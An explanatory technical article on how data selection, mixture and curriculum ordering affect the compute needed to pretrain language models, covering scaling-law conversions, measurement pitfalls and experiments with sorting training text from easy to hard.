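# Training curricula, data ordering and the compute needed to train a language model

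## What counts as a compute saving and how it is measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers build one mainly by pretraining it, which means running a huge collection of documents through the network in batches and adjusting it slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. Most of the cost comes from pretraining, which *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) puts at more than 95% of the total for DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model. Some research tries to make pretraining cheaper by changing the data rather than the network or the chips: which documents go in, in what proportions and in what order. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues named one version of this idea "curriculum learning" in 2009, after the way teachers begin with easy material.

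Claimed savings vary widely. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Random Sampling* that small language models trained on sorted text matched an ordinary run in 18–45% fewer training steps. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the makers of DCLM, a filtered web corpus, claim a tenfold gain in efficiency. The two figures are in different units, and each depends on choices that the number alone doesn't show.

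### Tokens, loss and compute

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2's tokenizer, still common in small experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The loss is the average, over many positions, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually comes next. A lower loss means better predictions. A model that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8, and one that always put 25% on the right token would have a loss of 1.39. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss.

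Longer tokens are harder to predict, so losses under different tokenizers are not directly comparable. Converting them to bits per byte makes them comparable. This means dividing the loss by 0.693 to get bits, then by the average number of bytes per token, so a loss of 3.0 on four-byte tokens becomes 1.08 bits per byte.

At each training step, the program takes a batch of text (about a million tokens in Zhang and colleagues' runs), computes the loss, and adjusts each of the network's parameters slightly to reduce the loss. For each token, this takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter to make the prediction and four more to work out the adjustment. The usual estimate of training compute is therefore C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters (those the model uses for any one token) and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with a billion active parameters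 on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 floating-point operations (FLOPs).

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that roughly this ratio, 20 tokens per parameter, gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. Researchers call it Chinchilla-optimal, after the model in that work. Developers often overtrain, which means training a small model on far more tokens than this ratio, because a small model takes less compute to run.

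Across runs of different sizes, loss falls with compute along a smooth curve, which researchers fit and call a scaling law:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−γ)

E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes because text is never fully predictable. The rest is the reducible loss. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers (the standard architecture for language models) with 1.6 to 29 million parameters on C4, a public web corpus. They set E at 1.9 and fitted A = 86.2 and γ = 0.093. On that curve, the loss is 4.16 at 10^17 FLOPs and 3.73 at 10^18 FLOPs.

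The learning rate sets how far each step moves the parameters. A learning-rate schedule usually raises it over a short warm-up, holds it high or lets it fall slowly, and then brings it close to zero at the end. This final decay improves the model more than its length would suggest. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers split three branches off the main training run and decayed the learning rate on each. The branches ended near 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens, and scores rose quickly on all three once the decay began. A model in the middle of its schedule therefore looks worse than it would if the developer had planned to stop there. This has led to errors in many reported savings.

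### Four decisions that share a name

For a developer with a pool of web pages, program code and mathematics, data selection means choosing which documents to use, for instance by dropping pages that a filter marks as spam. The data mixture is the proportion of each type, say 70% web pages, 20% code and 10% mathematics. Data ordering is the sequence in which the model is trained on a fixed set of examples, such as short documents before long ones instead of the usual shuffled order. The developer can also keep the text the same and train in stages, starting with short sequences or a small network and increasing the length or size during the run.

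People call all of these a "curriculum", but the word is most useful for a deliberate ordering or schedule. It helps to check which of the four decisions a paper changed. Researchers can isolate the effect of data ordering by shuffling the same documents and training again. They have no such control for a new selection or mixture, because the two models have trained on different text.

Real training recipes combine decisions about which data to use, in what proportions and in what order. Mid-training, a late phase of pretraining on a smaller and more carefully chosen mixture, changes both the proportions and the order. Even a study of ordering can change which data the model sees. Zhang and colleagues' quadratic pacing schedule, for example, divides the text into ten groups by difficulty and takes more tokens from the hard groups, so the model trains on harder text than the baseline does,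 as well as in a different order.

### The compute multiplier

If the old recipe reaches a certain quality with compute C and the new recipe reaches the same quality with C/f(C), then f(C) is the compute multiplier. Gundlach and colleagues call this the compute-equivalent gain, and they write it as a function of C because a saving measured at 10^18 FLOPs can be larger or smaller at 10^25 FLOPs. The multiplier depends on the baseline, which is the old recipe. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) matched a 2020 model, GPT-3 13B, with roughly 20 times less compute, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer on the same text was 1.8x.

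If the new recipe saves a fraction s of the compute, the multiplier is 1/(1 − s). So 18% fewer steps is 1.22x, 45% fewer is 1.82x, and 90% fewer is 10x. Percentages make large savings look closer together than they are. Although 90% is only twice 45%, it would take almost four separate 45% savings, compounding fully, to reach 10x.

The wording of a reported saving can also be ambiguous. Chen and colleagues mention a "40% compute efficiency gain" from Muon, a newer method for computing parameter updates. This could mean a 1.4x gain, which is 29% less compute, or 40% less compute, which is a 1.67x gain.

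A percentage of training steps equals the same percentage of compute only when every step uses the same amount of compute. This holds for sorted data with a fixed model and batch, but not when the sequences or the network grow during the run, because early steps then use less compute than late ones.

On a plot of loss against compute, the multiplier f is the horizontal distance between two recipes' curves, and the quality gap is the vertical distance. Chen and colleagues define f by fitting a scaling law to each architecture, solving it for the compute needed to reach a given loss, and comparing the results. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) measures it more directly, by interpolating linearly between the baseline's runs at several budgets. Beyond the largest run, the last line is extended at the same slope, so multipliers from that region are extrapolations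 and less reliable.

### What a small gap in loss is worth

Say a new recipe cuts the reducible loss by a fraction x at every level of compute. It matches the old recipe when

(1 − x) × A × (C/f)^(−γ) = A × C^(−γ)

and A and C cancel, which leaves

f = (1 − x)^(−1/γ)

With γ = 0.093, the exponent 1/γ is 10.75, so small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. Cutting reducible loss by 2% is equivalent to training with 0.98^(−10.75), or 1.24, times the compute, and cutting it by 19% is equivalent to training with 9.6 times the compute. On Gundlach and colleagues' curve, the reducible loss at 10^17 FLOPs is 2.26. At that point, the 2% cut lowers the total loss from 4.16 to 4.12, and the 19% cut lowers it to 3.73, which the old recipe needs about ten times the compute to reach.

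Hoffmann and colleagues used different data and a different tokenizer, and their exponent was 0.154. With that exponent, the same 2% cut corresponds to a compute saving of only 1.14x, and the 19% cut to 3.9x.

| Compute saved | Multiplier | Cut in reducible loss needed, exponent 0.093 | Cut needed, exponent 0.154 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1.22x | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| 45% | 1.82x | 5.4% | 8.8% |
| 50% | 2x | 6.2% | 10.1% |
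| 90% | 10x | 19.3% | 29.9% |

The exponent depends on the text, the tokenizer and how well the researchers tuned their runs, so the curve should be fitted to the baseline's own runs on its own data. An exponent borrowed from another paper gives a rough estimate at best. The conversion also magnifies noise in the measured loss. At 10^17 FLOPs on the 0.093 curve, an error of 0.01 in the loss shifts the multiplier by about 5%.

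Papers tend to report cuts in total loss, and a given percentage cut in total loss corresponds to a larger compute saving than the same percentage cut in reducible loss. At the same point on the curve, where total loss is 4.16, a 2% cut in total loss is a 3.7% cut in reducible loss. That corresponds to a compute saving of 1.50x, compared with 1.24x for a 2% cut in reducible loss. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) reports measurements for a change to the connections between a network's layers. Training loss was 2.7% lower than an ordinary transformer's at the largest of four model sizes, and the average speedup over the four was 1.58x. Two rival designs cut loss by 1.6% and 1.8% at that size, and their average speedups were 1.30x and 1.35x.

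The conversion also depends on whether the baseline's model size can change. A scaling law in compute allows the extra compute to go toward a larger model as well as more text, whereas Wen and colleagues hold model size fixed and ask how many more tokens the baseline would need. The two methods give similar results for Chinchilla-optimal models, but the results diverge as models are overtrained. Hoffmann and colleagues' full formula for loss is L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. By this formula, a billion-parameter baseline trained on 20 billion tokens would need 1.13x as many tokens to match a 2% cut in reducible loss. At 200 billion tokens it would need 1.18x as many, because more than half of the reducible loss then comes from the model's small size, and more text doesn't reduce that part.

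### Reaching a target or finishing a run

An older way to measure efficiency is to fix a target and count the compute needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition, using the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network, as the target. By 2019 the compute required had fallen 44-fold. But AlexNet had come within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. Hernandez and Brown calculate that the measured reduction would have been 30-fold if AlexNet's makers had stopped training then.

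The measured saving also depends on the target score when text is sorted. When Zhang and colleagues ordered documents by length with quadratic pacing, the model reached the baseline's performance in 29.8% fewer steps (a 1.42x speedup) and 99.5% of the baseline's peak in 44.8% fewer (1.81x). Scores flatten out late in a run, so a target half a percent lower is reached much earlier. The 45.3% saving at the top of their 18–45% range, for text sorted by how many tokens its words break into, is also for reaching 99.5% of the baseline's best score, so I would not read it as the saving for matching the baseline.

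Learning-rate schedules can also distort measured efficiency. Hernandez and Brown found that many of their networks reached the target on the 31st pass through the training data, when the learning rate dropped tenfold. Smoothing the schedule often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold without meaningfully changing the final result.

Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, describe a mistake in comparisons between training methods. A researcher trains a baseline and a new method for the same number of steps. The new method's steps are quicker, so it finishes first, and the researcher compares it with the baseline at that moment. The baseline does poorly because it is still mid-schedule, with a high learning rate. With a shorter schedule, it might have done just as well in the same time. *EvoLM* (2025) tests this directly. Checkpoints at 20 and 40 billion tokens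 from a 160-billion-token run did consistently worse than separate models trained to completion on 20 and 40 billion tokens. The ranking of two methods can even reverse during training. Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimizers and saw loss curves cross more than once during learning-rate decay.

The remedy is to give each recipe a fixed budget, finish the learning-rate decay within it, compare the final results, and repeat at several budgets. Kaddour and colleagues did this for two older language models, BERT and T5, with budgets of 6, 12 and 24 hours. At 24 hours, none of the efficient training methods they tried beat the baseline on test tasks. This approach takes more compute than reading numbers off one pair of curves, which is probably why so many papers skip it.

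When to measure a saving depends on how the developer will use the model. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that schedules with learning rate decay gave the best scores at the end of mid-training, but a constant learning rate gave the best scores after supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model trains on example answers. A developer who ships fine-tuned models should therefore measure the saving after fine-tuning.

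### Loss or benchmark scores

Loss on a shared held-out sample is a fair and precise way to compare two orderings of the same documents. Loss is no longer a fair measure when the documents differ. A model trained on repetitive text can have a very low loss on similar text simply because such text is easy to predict. Testing both models on the same sample only partly helps, because it favours the model whose training data is more like the sample.

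Comparisons of datasets therefore tend to rely on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained models on public text collections from 2019 to 2025 with one shared tokenizer and scored them on OLMES, a group of ten fairly easy benchmarks. It took the baseline collection's score at a given compute budget and looked for the smallest budget at which the other collection reached that score. At 10^19 FLOPs, the newer data was 12.0 times as efficient as the 2019 data.

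The 12.0x figure depends on OLMES as well as on the data. The Pile, which includes scientific papers, code, patents and legal opinions, came out well below OpenWebText, an earlier set of web pages linked from Reddit. Patel and Han think this is because OLMES consists mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English prose, for which patents and code are little help. They expect tests of coding or problem solving to give very different figures. Scores are also noisier than losses, so for each point on their scaling curves they trained a model at least three times, from different random starts.

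Gains in loss do not always improve benchmark scores. At 1.2 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues measured a speedup in loss of about 1.1x for Muon over AdamW, the standard optimizer, but Muon's average benchmark score was slightly lower (66.98 versus 67.15).

### Costs outside the training run

The multiplier described so far compares one training run with another. But a method that works on data often needs compute before the run starts, so the multiplier should be the old recipe's compute divided by the total the new one uses for training, scoring documents, trial runs and generating any text written by another model.

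The compute needed for scoring depends mostly on the scorer. Zhang and colleagues count it as zero, which is reasonable for measures such as readability or how well a document compresses, since they don't involve a large network. But a neural scorer uses about two operations per parameter for every token it reads, including those in the documents it rejects. If a one-billion-parameter scorer picks the best tenth of a pool for a seven-billion-parameter model, scoring adds 48% to the training compute and reduces a 2x multiplier to 1.35x. If the same scorer picks the same share for a 70-billion-parameter model, it adds under 5%, and the multiplier is 1.91x.

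*Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) examines this trade-off by simulation. With a small compute budget, a simple method based on word lists can beat more complex ones. Scoring by perplexity becomes worthwhile at medium budgets. Methods that compute a gradient for each document (the adjustment it would make to the parameters) are worthwhile only when training takes far more compute than selection, for example when the final model is much larger than the scoring model. A survey, *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), uses similar accounting to conclude that compute-intensive selection is worthwhile only when the training run is large enough to make selection a small share of the total compute.

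Some methods score examples during training, which adds computation at every step. Selective backprop computes the loss on a large batch and trains only on the examples with the highest loss. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests with BERT, it scored 75.3 on a set of language tasks after six hours, compared with 77.1 for ordinary training. After 24 hours, the scores were 77.9 and 78.3. Even when the researchers didn't count the extra computation, ordinary training did about as well.

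Proxy models are small models that a developer trains to predict which data choice will suit a large one. Thirty such runs, each using 1% of the baseline's compute, would reduce a 1.5x saving to 1.03x. How much of the proxy compute to count depends on the laboratory. One that has to search for its own data mixture would count all thirty runs, while one that copies a published mixture would count none. A laboratory that reuses its mixture in ten models would count a tenth of the proxy compute toward each.

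Generating synthetic text, which one model writes to train another, can be the largest use of compute. A generator with 30 billion active parameters uses about 60 billion operations to write a token, while a seven-billion-parameter model uses 42 billion to train on it once. A comparison that counts only the training leaves out more than half of the compute. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act include an annex on estimating training compute. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* lists synthetic data generation among the things that developers have to count under these guidelines.

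## Sorting pretraining text from easy to hard

Sorting is about the easiest change a developer can make to a training recipe, because the documents, the model and the number of steps stay the same, and scoring the text can take minutes. Few large projects do it. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a technical report on cheaper training, describes the more usual practice. The developers of Olmo 3 32B, an open model, shuffled their training sequences across the entire data mixture for the first stage. SmolLM3's developers also shuffled, but kept the sources separate and drew from each in proportion to its weight in the mixture.

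A shuffled batch is a random sample of the whole dataset, so the updates it produces are, on average, those the whole dataset would give. Sorting biases the updates towards whatever kind of text is in the current batch, such as children's stories. It helps only if it speeds up learning enough to make up for this bias and for whatever the network forgets before the run ends.

### The original idea

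Bengio and colleagues took their argument from optimization, where a standard trick for a hard problem is to solve a smoothed version first and then gradually restore the detail. Their 2009 paper defines a curriculum as a sequence of reweighted versions of the training data:

Q_λ(z) ∝ W_λ(z) × P(z)

P(z) is the ordinary probability of drawing example z, λ runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end, and W is a weight between 0 and 1. Hard examples start with a low weight. Weights can only rise, so easy examples never drop out. The variety of the examples also has to grow, and at λ = 1 every weight is 1, so the model finishes on the original data. A strict sort doesn't fit this definition because it finishes on the hardest documents alone, although people now call both a curriculum.

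One network learned to classify shapes, first from squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then from rectangles, ellipses and triangles of any kind. It classified new shapes best when the easy set took up half the training time. A small language model started with passages that used only the 5,000 most common words, and its vocabulary grew by another 5,000 with each pass through Wikipedia, up to 20,000. It ended up predicting the next word better than a model that had the full vocabulary from the start. Both networks were tiny by today's standards, and both curricula changed the selection of training examples as well as their order.

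### A puzzle where order provably helps

The clearest theory is about learning parities. The input is a string of d bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The learner has to find out which k bits are used. With d = 30 and k = 5, there are 142,506 possible sets.

Suppose every bit is a fair coin flip. Then no single bit correlates with the label, and neither does any pair, triple or group of four. Only the complete set of five does. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, improves a network by following correlations between inputs and labels, so here it has almost nothing to follow. (Linear algebra cracks the puzzle quickly if the labels contain no errors, but gradient descent doesn't work that way.)

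Now make the inputs easier by setting each bit to +1 with probability 0.9. On average only three of the 30 bits are −1. When an input has just one −1, its label shows directly whether that bit belongs to the secret set. Over all the easy inputs, the average value of a bit is 0.8, and the average of a bit times the label is

0.8^(k−1) = 0.8^4 = 0.41 for a bit in the secret set

0.8^(k+1) = 0.8^6 = 0.26 for any other bit

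About 2,000 examples are enough to distinguish the two groups of bits, so the learner can then move on to fair coin flips with the five relevant bits identified. Doubling the string to 60 bits raises the number of possible secret sets 38-fold, to 5.5 million, but doesn't change the averages of 0.41 and 0.26.

In 2023, Elisabetta Cornacchia and Elchanan Mossel proved a similar result for neural networks. When the inputs are fair coin flips, the work needed to learn a parity grows as d^Ω(k), a power of d that rises with k, the size of the secret set. A curriculum that starts with biased inputs reduces this to d^O(1), a fixed power of d. They also described a family of functions, called Hamming mixtures, for which a curriculum with a limited number of stages doesn't help.

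Their easy inputs are extra data that the ordinary learner never sees, so the result is partly about data selection. In the same year, Emmanuel Abbe, Cornacchia and Aryo Lotfi avoided this by fixing a mixture of sparse inputs (few bits set to −1) and dense ones, then comparing different training orders. In the regime they analysed, a two-layer network trained on the sparse inputs first could learn the parity in fewer steps than any fully connected network, even a wider or deeper one, would need to learn it from the shuffled mixture.

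Small transformers can show the same pattern. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) trained them on sequences that follow several different recurrence rules, with some of the inputs hidden. The models failed to generalise when trained on all the rules together, but succeeded when the rules were added one at a time, up to five rules with two layers and ten with four. Accuracy on the first rule dropped when the second was added, then recovered as training continued.

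Summerfield (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, attributes such results to a bias towards simplicity. People and networks both tend to settle on rules that are too simple for the task, and the networks compress their internal representations as they do so. Teaching simple rules before exceptions helped both overcome this bias, and helped most when the learner had already practised on simple tasks.

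Ordinary text is very different from a parity function. It contains many short-range regularities, such as common word pairs, that a network can learn straight away from shuffled batches. The theory proves that order can matter a great deal for some problems, but experiments are needed to tell whether training on web pages is one of them.

### What models learn first without a curriculum

In *When Do Curricula Work?* (2021), Xiaoxia Wu, Ethan Dyer and Behnam Neyshabur found that image classifiers learn images in a highly consistent order even when the images aren't sorted. They then tried thousands of orderings: easy first, hard first, and a control in which the training set grew over time but in random order. On standard benchmarks the control matched or beat the sorted runs, so any gain came from the growing training set rather than the sorting. Easy-first training did help when training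 time was short or the data was noisy. Pretraining arguably meets both conditions, since most models see each web page only once or a few times and many pages are junk.

Language models also learn skills in a consistent order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, propose an "implicit curriculum hypothesis", which holds that skills appear in a stable order across models, with simple skills before the combinations that depend on them. They tested nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 small tasks. Fifty-three were simple, such as copying a word or turning "run" into "running", and 38 chained simple tasks together, such as forming "running" and then putting it in capitals. For each model, they ranked the tasks by the first checkpoint at which accuracy passed a fixed threshold, then compared the rankings across models.

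We can compare the order in which nine models learned the same tasks. The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. The nine models included two from the same project, one trained mostly on code and the other mostly on prose. The models learned copying first, then simple string operations, then extracting facts from a passage, then logic and simple world knowledge, and finally arithmetic with several steps. They mostly learned chained tasks after the simpler tasks that they combine.

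The agreement holds when Liu and colleagues count a skill as learned at a fixed accuracy, such as 80%, but not when they set the threshold as a fraction of each model's best score. If a task is hard for every model, they will all reach 80% on it late or never, and tasks on which a model never reaches 80% tie for last in its ranking. Some of the 0.81 therefore probably comes from the same tasks being hard for every model.

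If some skills are prerequisites for others, a developer who supplies the prerequisites early could need less data to teach the others. But if networks already learn the prerequisites first from ordinary training data, sorting the data would help less. Liu and colleagues observed existing training runs without reordering any data, so their results can't show which effect is larger.

### Scoring the text and pacing the run

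A developer who wants to sort text first needs a number for the difficulty of each document. Zhang and colleagues started with fifteen candidates, dropped those that mostly duplicated one another, and kept six:

- compression ratio, which is how far a compression program can shrink the text;
- lexical diversity, measured by a score called MTLD, which is roughly how many words go by before the vocabulary becomes repetitive;
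- readability, measured by the Flesch Reading Ease formula;
- perplexity under a small, cheap language model;
- fertility, which is the average number of tokens per word;
- length in tokens.

The Flesch formula shows how crude such measures can be:

Reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

On the Flesch reading-ease scale, where higher scores mean easier text, a text with 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores 64.7, and one with 25 words and 1.8 syllables scores 29.2, regardless of subject. *Beyond Repetition* (2025) objects that most pretraining studies confuse difficult language with difficult content in this way. Sorting from easy to hard by this score would put a plain explanation of a hard theorem too early and an account of a football match written in long words and sentences too late.

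Text that is hard for people can be easy for a language model. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining: An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) sorted text by how common its words are and put text with the rarest words first. Passages full of rare words were often program code or structured data, which models predict well. Across 100,000 sampled passages, those with more common words tended to have higher loss, with a correlation of 0.73.

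Next, the developer usually divides the text by difficulty into groups of equal size and shuffles the text within each group. Zhang and colleagues used ten groups. Using three gave similar or worse results, and using twenty gave no improvement in early training.

A pacing function then sets how many tokens the model gets from each group. Linear pacing takes the same number from every group, so the model sees the same spread of difficulty as in an ordinary run. Quadratic pacing takes a number proportional to (i + 1)^2 from group i. With ten groups, under 1% of the tokens come from the easiest group and 24% from the hardest. Inverse quadratic pacing does roughly the opposite, taking 26% from the easiest group and 0.3% from the hardest.

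A developer can arrange the training run in several ways. In a strict sort, the model trains on the whole dataset once, from the lowest score to the highest. With paced groups, it trains on ten blocks ordered from easy to hard, with the text shuffled within each block. An interleaved curriculum goes from easy to hard many times, for instance in ten rounds of a billion tokens each. The developer can also use a curriculum only as a warm-up and then continue on shuffled text. This is the most practical choice for a large project, because adding new documents to a sorted dataset means sorting it again.

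Two other kinds of ordering raise separate problems. Sorting by quality conflicts with learning-rate decay, and lengthening the sequences during the run changes the compute per step.

### Two hundred small models

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest of these experiments. They trained over 200 models, mainly with 0.5 billion parameters and on 10 billion tokens of CulturaX, a cleaned collection of web text. They scored each model by its average on eight benchmarks. The model and batch size stayed the same within each comparison, so the savings in steps convert directly to multipliers.

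Up to about 4 billion tokens, five of the six runs on strictly sorted text beat the shuffled baseline. The lead then narrowed, and by the end most of the sorted runs were level with the baseline or slightly above it. The run sorted by lexical diversity kept its advantage, with a best score 1.8% above the baseline's and 17.9% fewer steps, the lower end of the 18–45% range. The run sorted by perplexity started well and then got worse, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the high-perplexity text at the end, much of it noise.

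Paced and interleaved runs tended to do better. The table lists the settings for which the paper reports how soon a run matched the baseline's best score.

| Arrangement | Difficulty score | Fewer steps | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict sort | Length in tokens | 27.5% | 1.38x |
| Linear pacing | Lexical diversity | 31.7% | 1.46x |
| Linear pacing | Compression ratio | 39.5% | 1.65x |
| Quadratic pacing | Length in tokens | 29.8% | 1.42x |
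| Interleaved | Length in tokens | 23.5% | 1.31x |
| Interleaved | Compression ratio | 41.7% | 1.72x |
| Warm-up, then shuffled | Length in tokens | 20.7% | 1.26x |
| Warm-up, then shuffled | Readability | 40.0% | 1.67x |

The table leaves out the 45.3% saving, which was for reaching 99.5% of the baseline's best score. The largest saving for matching the baseline is 41.7%, or 1.72x.

Even that figure probably overstates the method's benefit, because the table shows only the successful combinations out of thirty (six scores times five arrangements). Interleaving helped with only two of the six scores; with the other four, it did about as well as the baseline or slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues repeated six of their best settings twice more and found that the advantage held on average, with little overlap between the curriculum and baseline runs. This is good evidence that the gains aren't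 pure luck, though each average still includes the original run that led them to choose the setting.

The benchmarks are also hard for models this small. A 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens in the same set-up averages about 46.5% on the eight tests, while random guessing would average about 40.6%. On three of them (ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and WinoGrande), the model does worse than guessing. The multipliers measure progress only within those roughly six points, and a gain of 1.8% is less than one point if the percentage is relative.

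Another limitation is that the learning rate stayed at 2 × 10^−4 throughout, so neither the baseline nor the sorted runs had the final decay that usually raises scores. A developer who decays the learning rate might keep all, some or none of the saving.

The readability runs started slowly, improved at a constant rate and were still improving at the end, when the quadratic version was 1.6% above the baseline. The paper describes sorting every score in ascending order, and a higher Flesch score means easier text, so these runs went from hard to easy unless Zhang and colleagues flipped the scale, which they don't mention.

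Some sorted runs peaked early and then declined, so they may have done well only because they had not yet reached the worst documents. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took the text that three of these runs had used up to their best checkpoints, shuffled it and trained new models on it. The new models beat the ordinary baseline, so leaving out the high-scoring text accounts for part of the gain. But they did worse than the models trained on the same text in order, so the ordering itself also accounts for part of it.

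The most durable gains came from using sorted text as a warm-up before shuffled text. The researchers took models trained on 10 billion sorted tokens and trained them on 10 billion shuffled ones. The model that started from the best checkpoint of the lexical diversity run ended 3.5% above a baseline trained only on shuffled text, and the one that started from the last checkpoint ended 2.6% above it. When the researchers extended this comparison to 100 billion tokens, the gap was about 3.1%. With a similar warm-up, a 1-billion-parameter model gained 2.1% and a 3-billion-parameter model 2.0%. The 100-billion-token result is surprising because sorted text made up at most a tenth of that run. It also comes from a single pair of runs with a constant learning rate, so it needs repeating with an ordinary schedule.

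Scoring 10 billion tokens with any one measure took 11 to 30 minutes on a large rented server and cost less than two dollars, while training the model took about 84 GPU-hours. This overhead is small enough for a developer to ignore when trying sorting. The main expense is finding out which of thirty settings works on a new corpus.

### Longer runs and reversed orders

Elgaar and Amiri trained much longer, on 300 billion tokens of the Pile. They used models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters from Pythia, a family designed for studying training. They cut the text into 2,048-token samples once and changed only the order of the samples, so all runs at a given size saw the same data. Besides word frequency, they sorted by the age at which people typically learn the words and by verb variation, which is the number of different verbs divided by the square root of the total number of verbs.

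The effects were inconsistent, even among grammar tests. The table shows accuracy after 300 billion tokens on two tests from BLiMP, a benchmark that measures whether a model assigns a higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones. It includes the best case for verb variation and the worst for word frequency.

| Test and order | 14M | 31M | 70M | 160M | 410M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
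| Object gaps in questions, sorted by verb variation | 54.6 | 74.2 | 77.5 | 76.2 | 82.2 |
| Object gaps in questions, shuffled | 42.4 | 55.5 | 63.9 | 75.0 | 83.7 |
| Superlative quantifiers, sorted by word frequency | 35.5 | 62.6 | 43.8 | 80.5 | 89.1 |
| Superlative quantifiers, shuffled | 61.9 | 63.1 | 75.5 | 95.3 | 85.6 |

Sorting by verb variation raised scores on questions by 12 to 19 points in the three smallest models and by 1 point at 160 million parameters, but lowered them by 1.5 points at 410 million. Sorting by frequency sharply lowered scores on superlatives at three of the five sizes. Sorting by the age at which people learn words made no consistent difference across the grammar tests.

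Elgaar and Amiri think sorting mostly helps small models stay stable late in training. They tracked the gradient noise scale, which measures how much the adjustments from different examples disagree relative to their average. It was higher in shuffled runs at 14 to 70 million parameters. In shuffled runs up to 160 million parameters, the output layer also began to rely on a few dominant directions late in training, and the loss got worse as this happened. This didn't happen in the sorted runs. At 410 million parameters the difference had largely gone, and the single comparison at 1 billion parameters, between shuffled text and text sorted by verb variation, followed the same trend.

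A 14-million-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens gets over 21,000 tokens per parameter, about a thousand times the Chinchilla-optimal ratio. In runs of 10 to 60 billion tokens, the different orderings gave similar results. Sorting made up for the small model's lack of capacity, so a developer training a large model has little reason to expect the same benefit.

To test whether direction matters, Elgaar and Amiri reversed the verb variation order. The reversed run had lower accuracy for most of training and no advantage at the end. This suggests that sorting alone does not explain the benefit of low-to-high order, but the control was a single 31-million-parameter model. Reversing the order removed only part of the stability benefit. The output layer deteriorated earlier than in the forward run but still ended up in a better state than with shuffled text.

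Sorting by any of these scores also changes which sources the model trains on at each point. The word-frequency order put much of the code from GitHub and the questions from Stack Exchange early in the run, medical abstracts near the middle and general web pages late. A shuffled run has about the same blend of sources throughout, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of source order. Sorting within each source would fix this, as Elgaar and Amiri point out. They report no saving in steps, so there is no multiplier to calculate.

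Dini, Domenichelli and colleagues, in *On the impact of pretraining data ordering*, used a single source and far more controls. They trained 65-million-parameter models three times over on ten million sentences from Italian Wikipedia, sorted by length or by one of two readability measures. They also tested each order in reverse and trained 30 models on random orders to see how much results vary by chance. No order consistently improved performance.

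Sorting did make their training faster. GPT-style models took 6 hours 21 minutes on average with random order and 4 hours 27 minutes when the sentences were sorted by length, whether shortest or longest first, a speedup of 1.43x. Their program padded every sentence in a batch to the length of the longest one, and sorted batches needed less padding. Anyone who trains on separate sentences can save time this way, but the saving doesn't come from faster learning. Developers who pack text end to end into full sequences, as Elgaar and Amiri did, have no padding to remove.

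### Writing the curriculum into the data

By late 2026, the results of sorting existing text looked inconsistent, so Maini (2026) began *Generative Curriculum Learning* by testing that inconsistency. One curriculum method raised scores by 6 percentage points on one corpus and lowered them by 6 on another. Only uniform sampling (ordinary shuffling) was reliable across corpora. A curriculum copied from a paper may therefore lower scores on a different corpus, so developers need to test it on the text they will use for training.

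Maini argues that the problem lies in the text. Web pages weren't written as a course, so the material for each stage may not exist, and sorting can't supply it. Maini proposes planning the stages first and then generating text for each one. For mathematics, this meant rewriting problems at seven levels of difficulty, from first grade to seventh. Models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters then trained on the problems either in grade order or shuffled. Those trained in grade order scored 3 to 6 points higher on GSM8K and MATH-500, two sets of mathematics problems, as measured by pass@8, which counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts is right. The approach also worked for code.

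Both models trained on the same rewritten problems, so the test isolates the effect of order. It is probably the best evidence that order can help a language model of useful size, but it is narrow. Grade order ends with the hardest problems, and some of the gain may come from finishing close to the level of the tests. The gain was measured in points after a fixed amount of training, with no count of the steps needed to match the shuffled model, so it can't be converted to a compute multiplier. The total compute would also include rewriting the problems, although the shuffled model needs that too.

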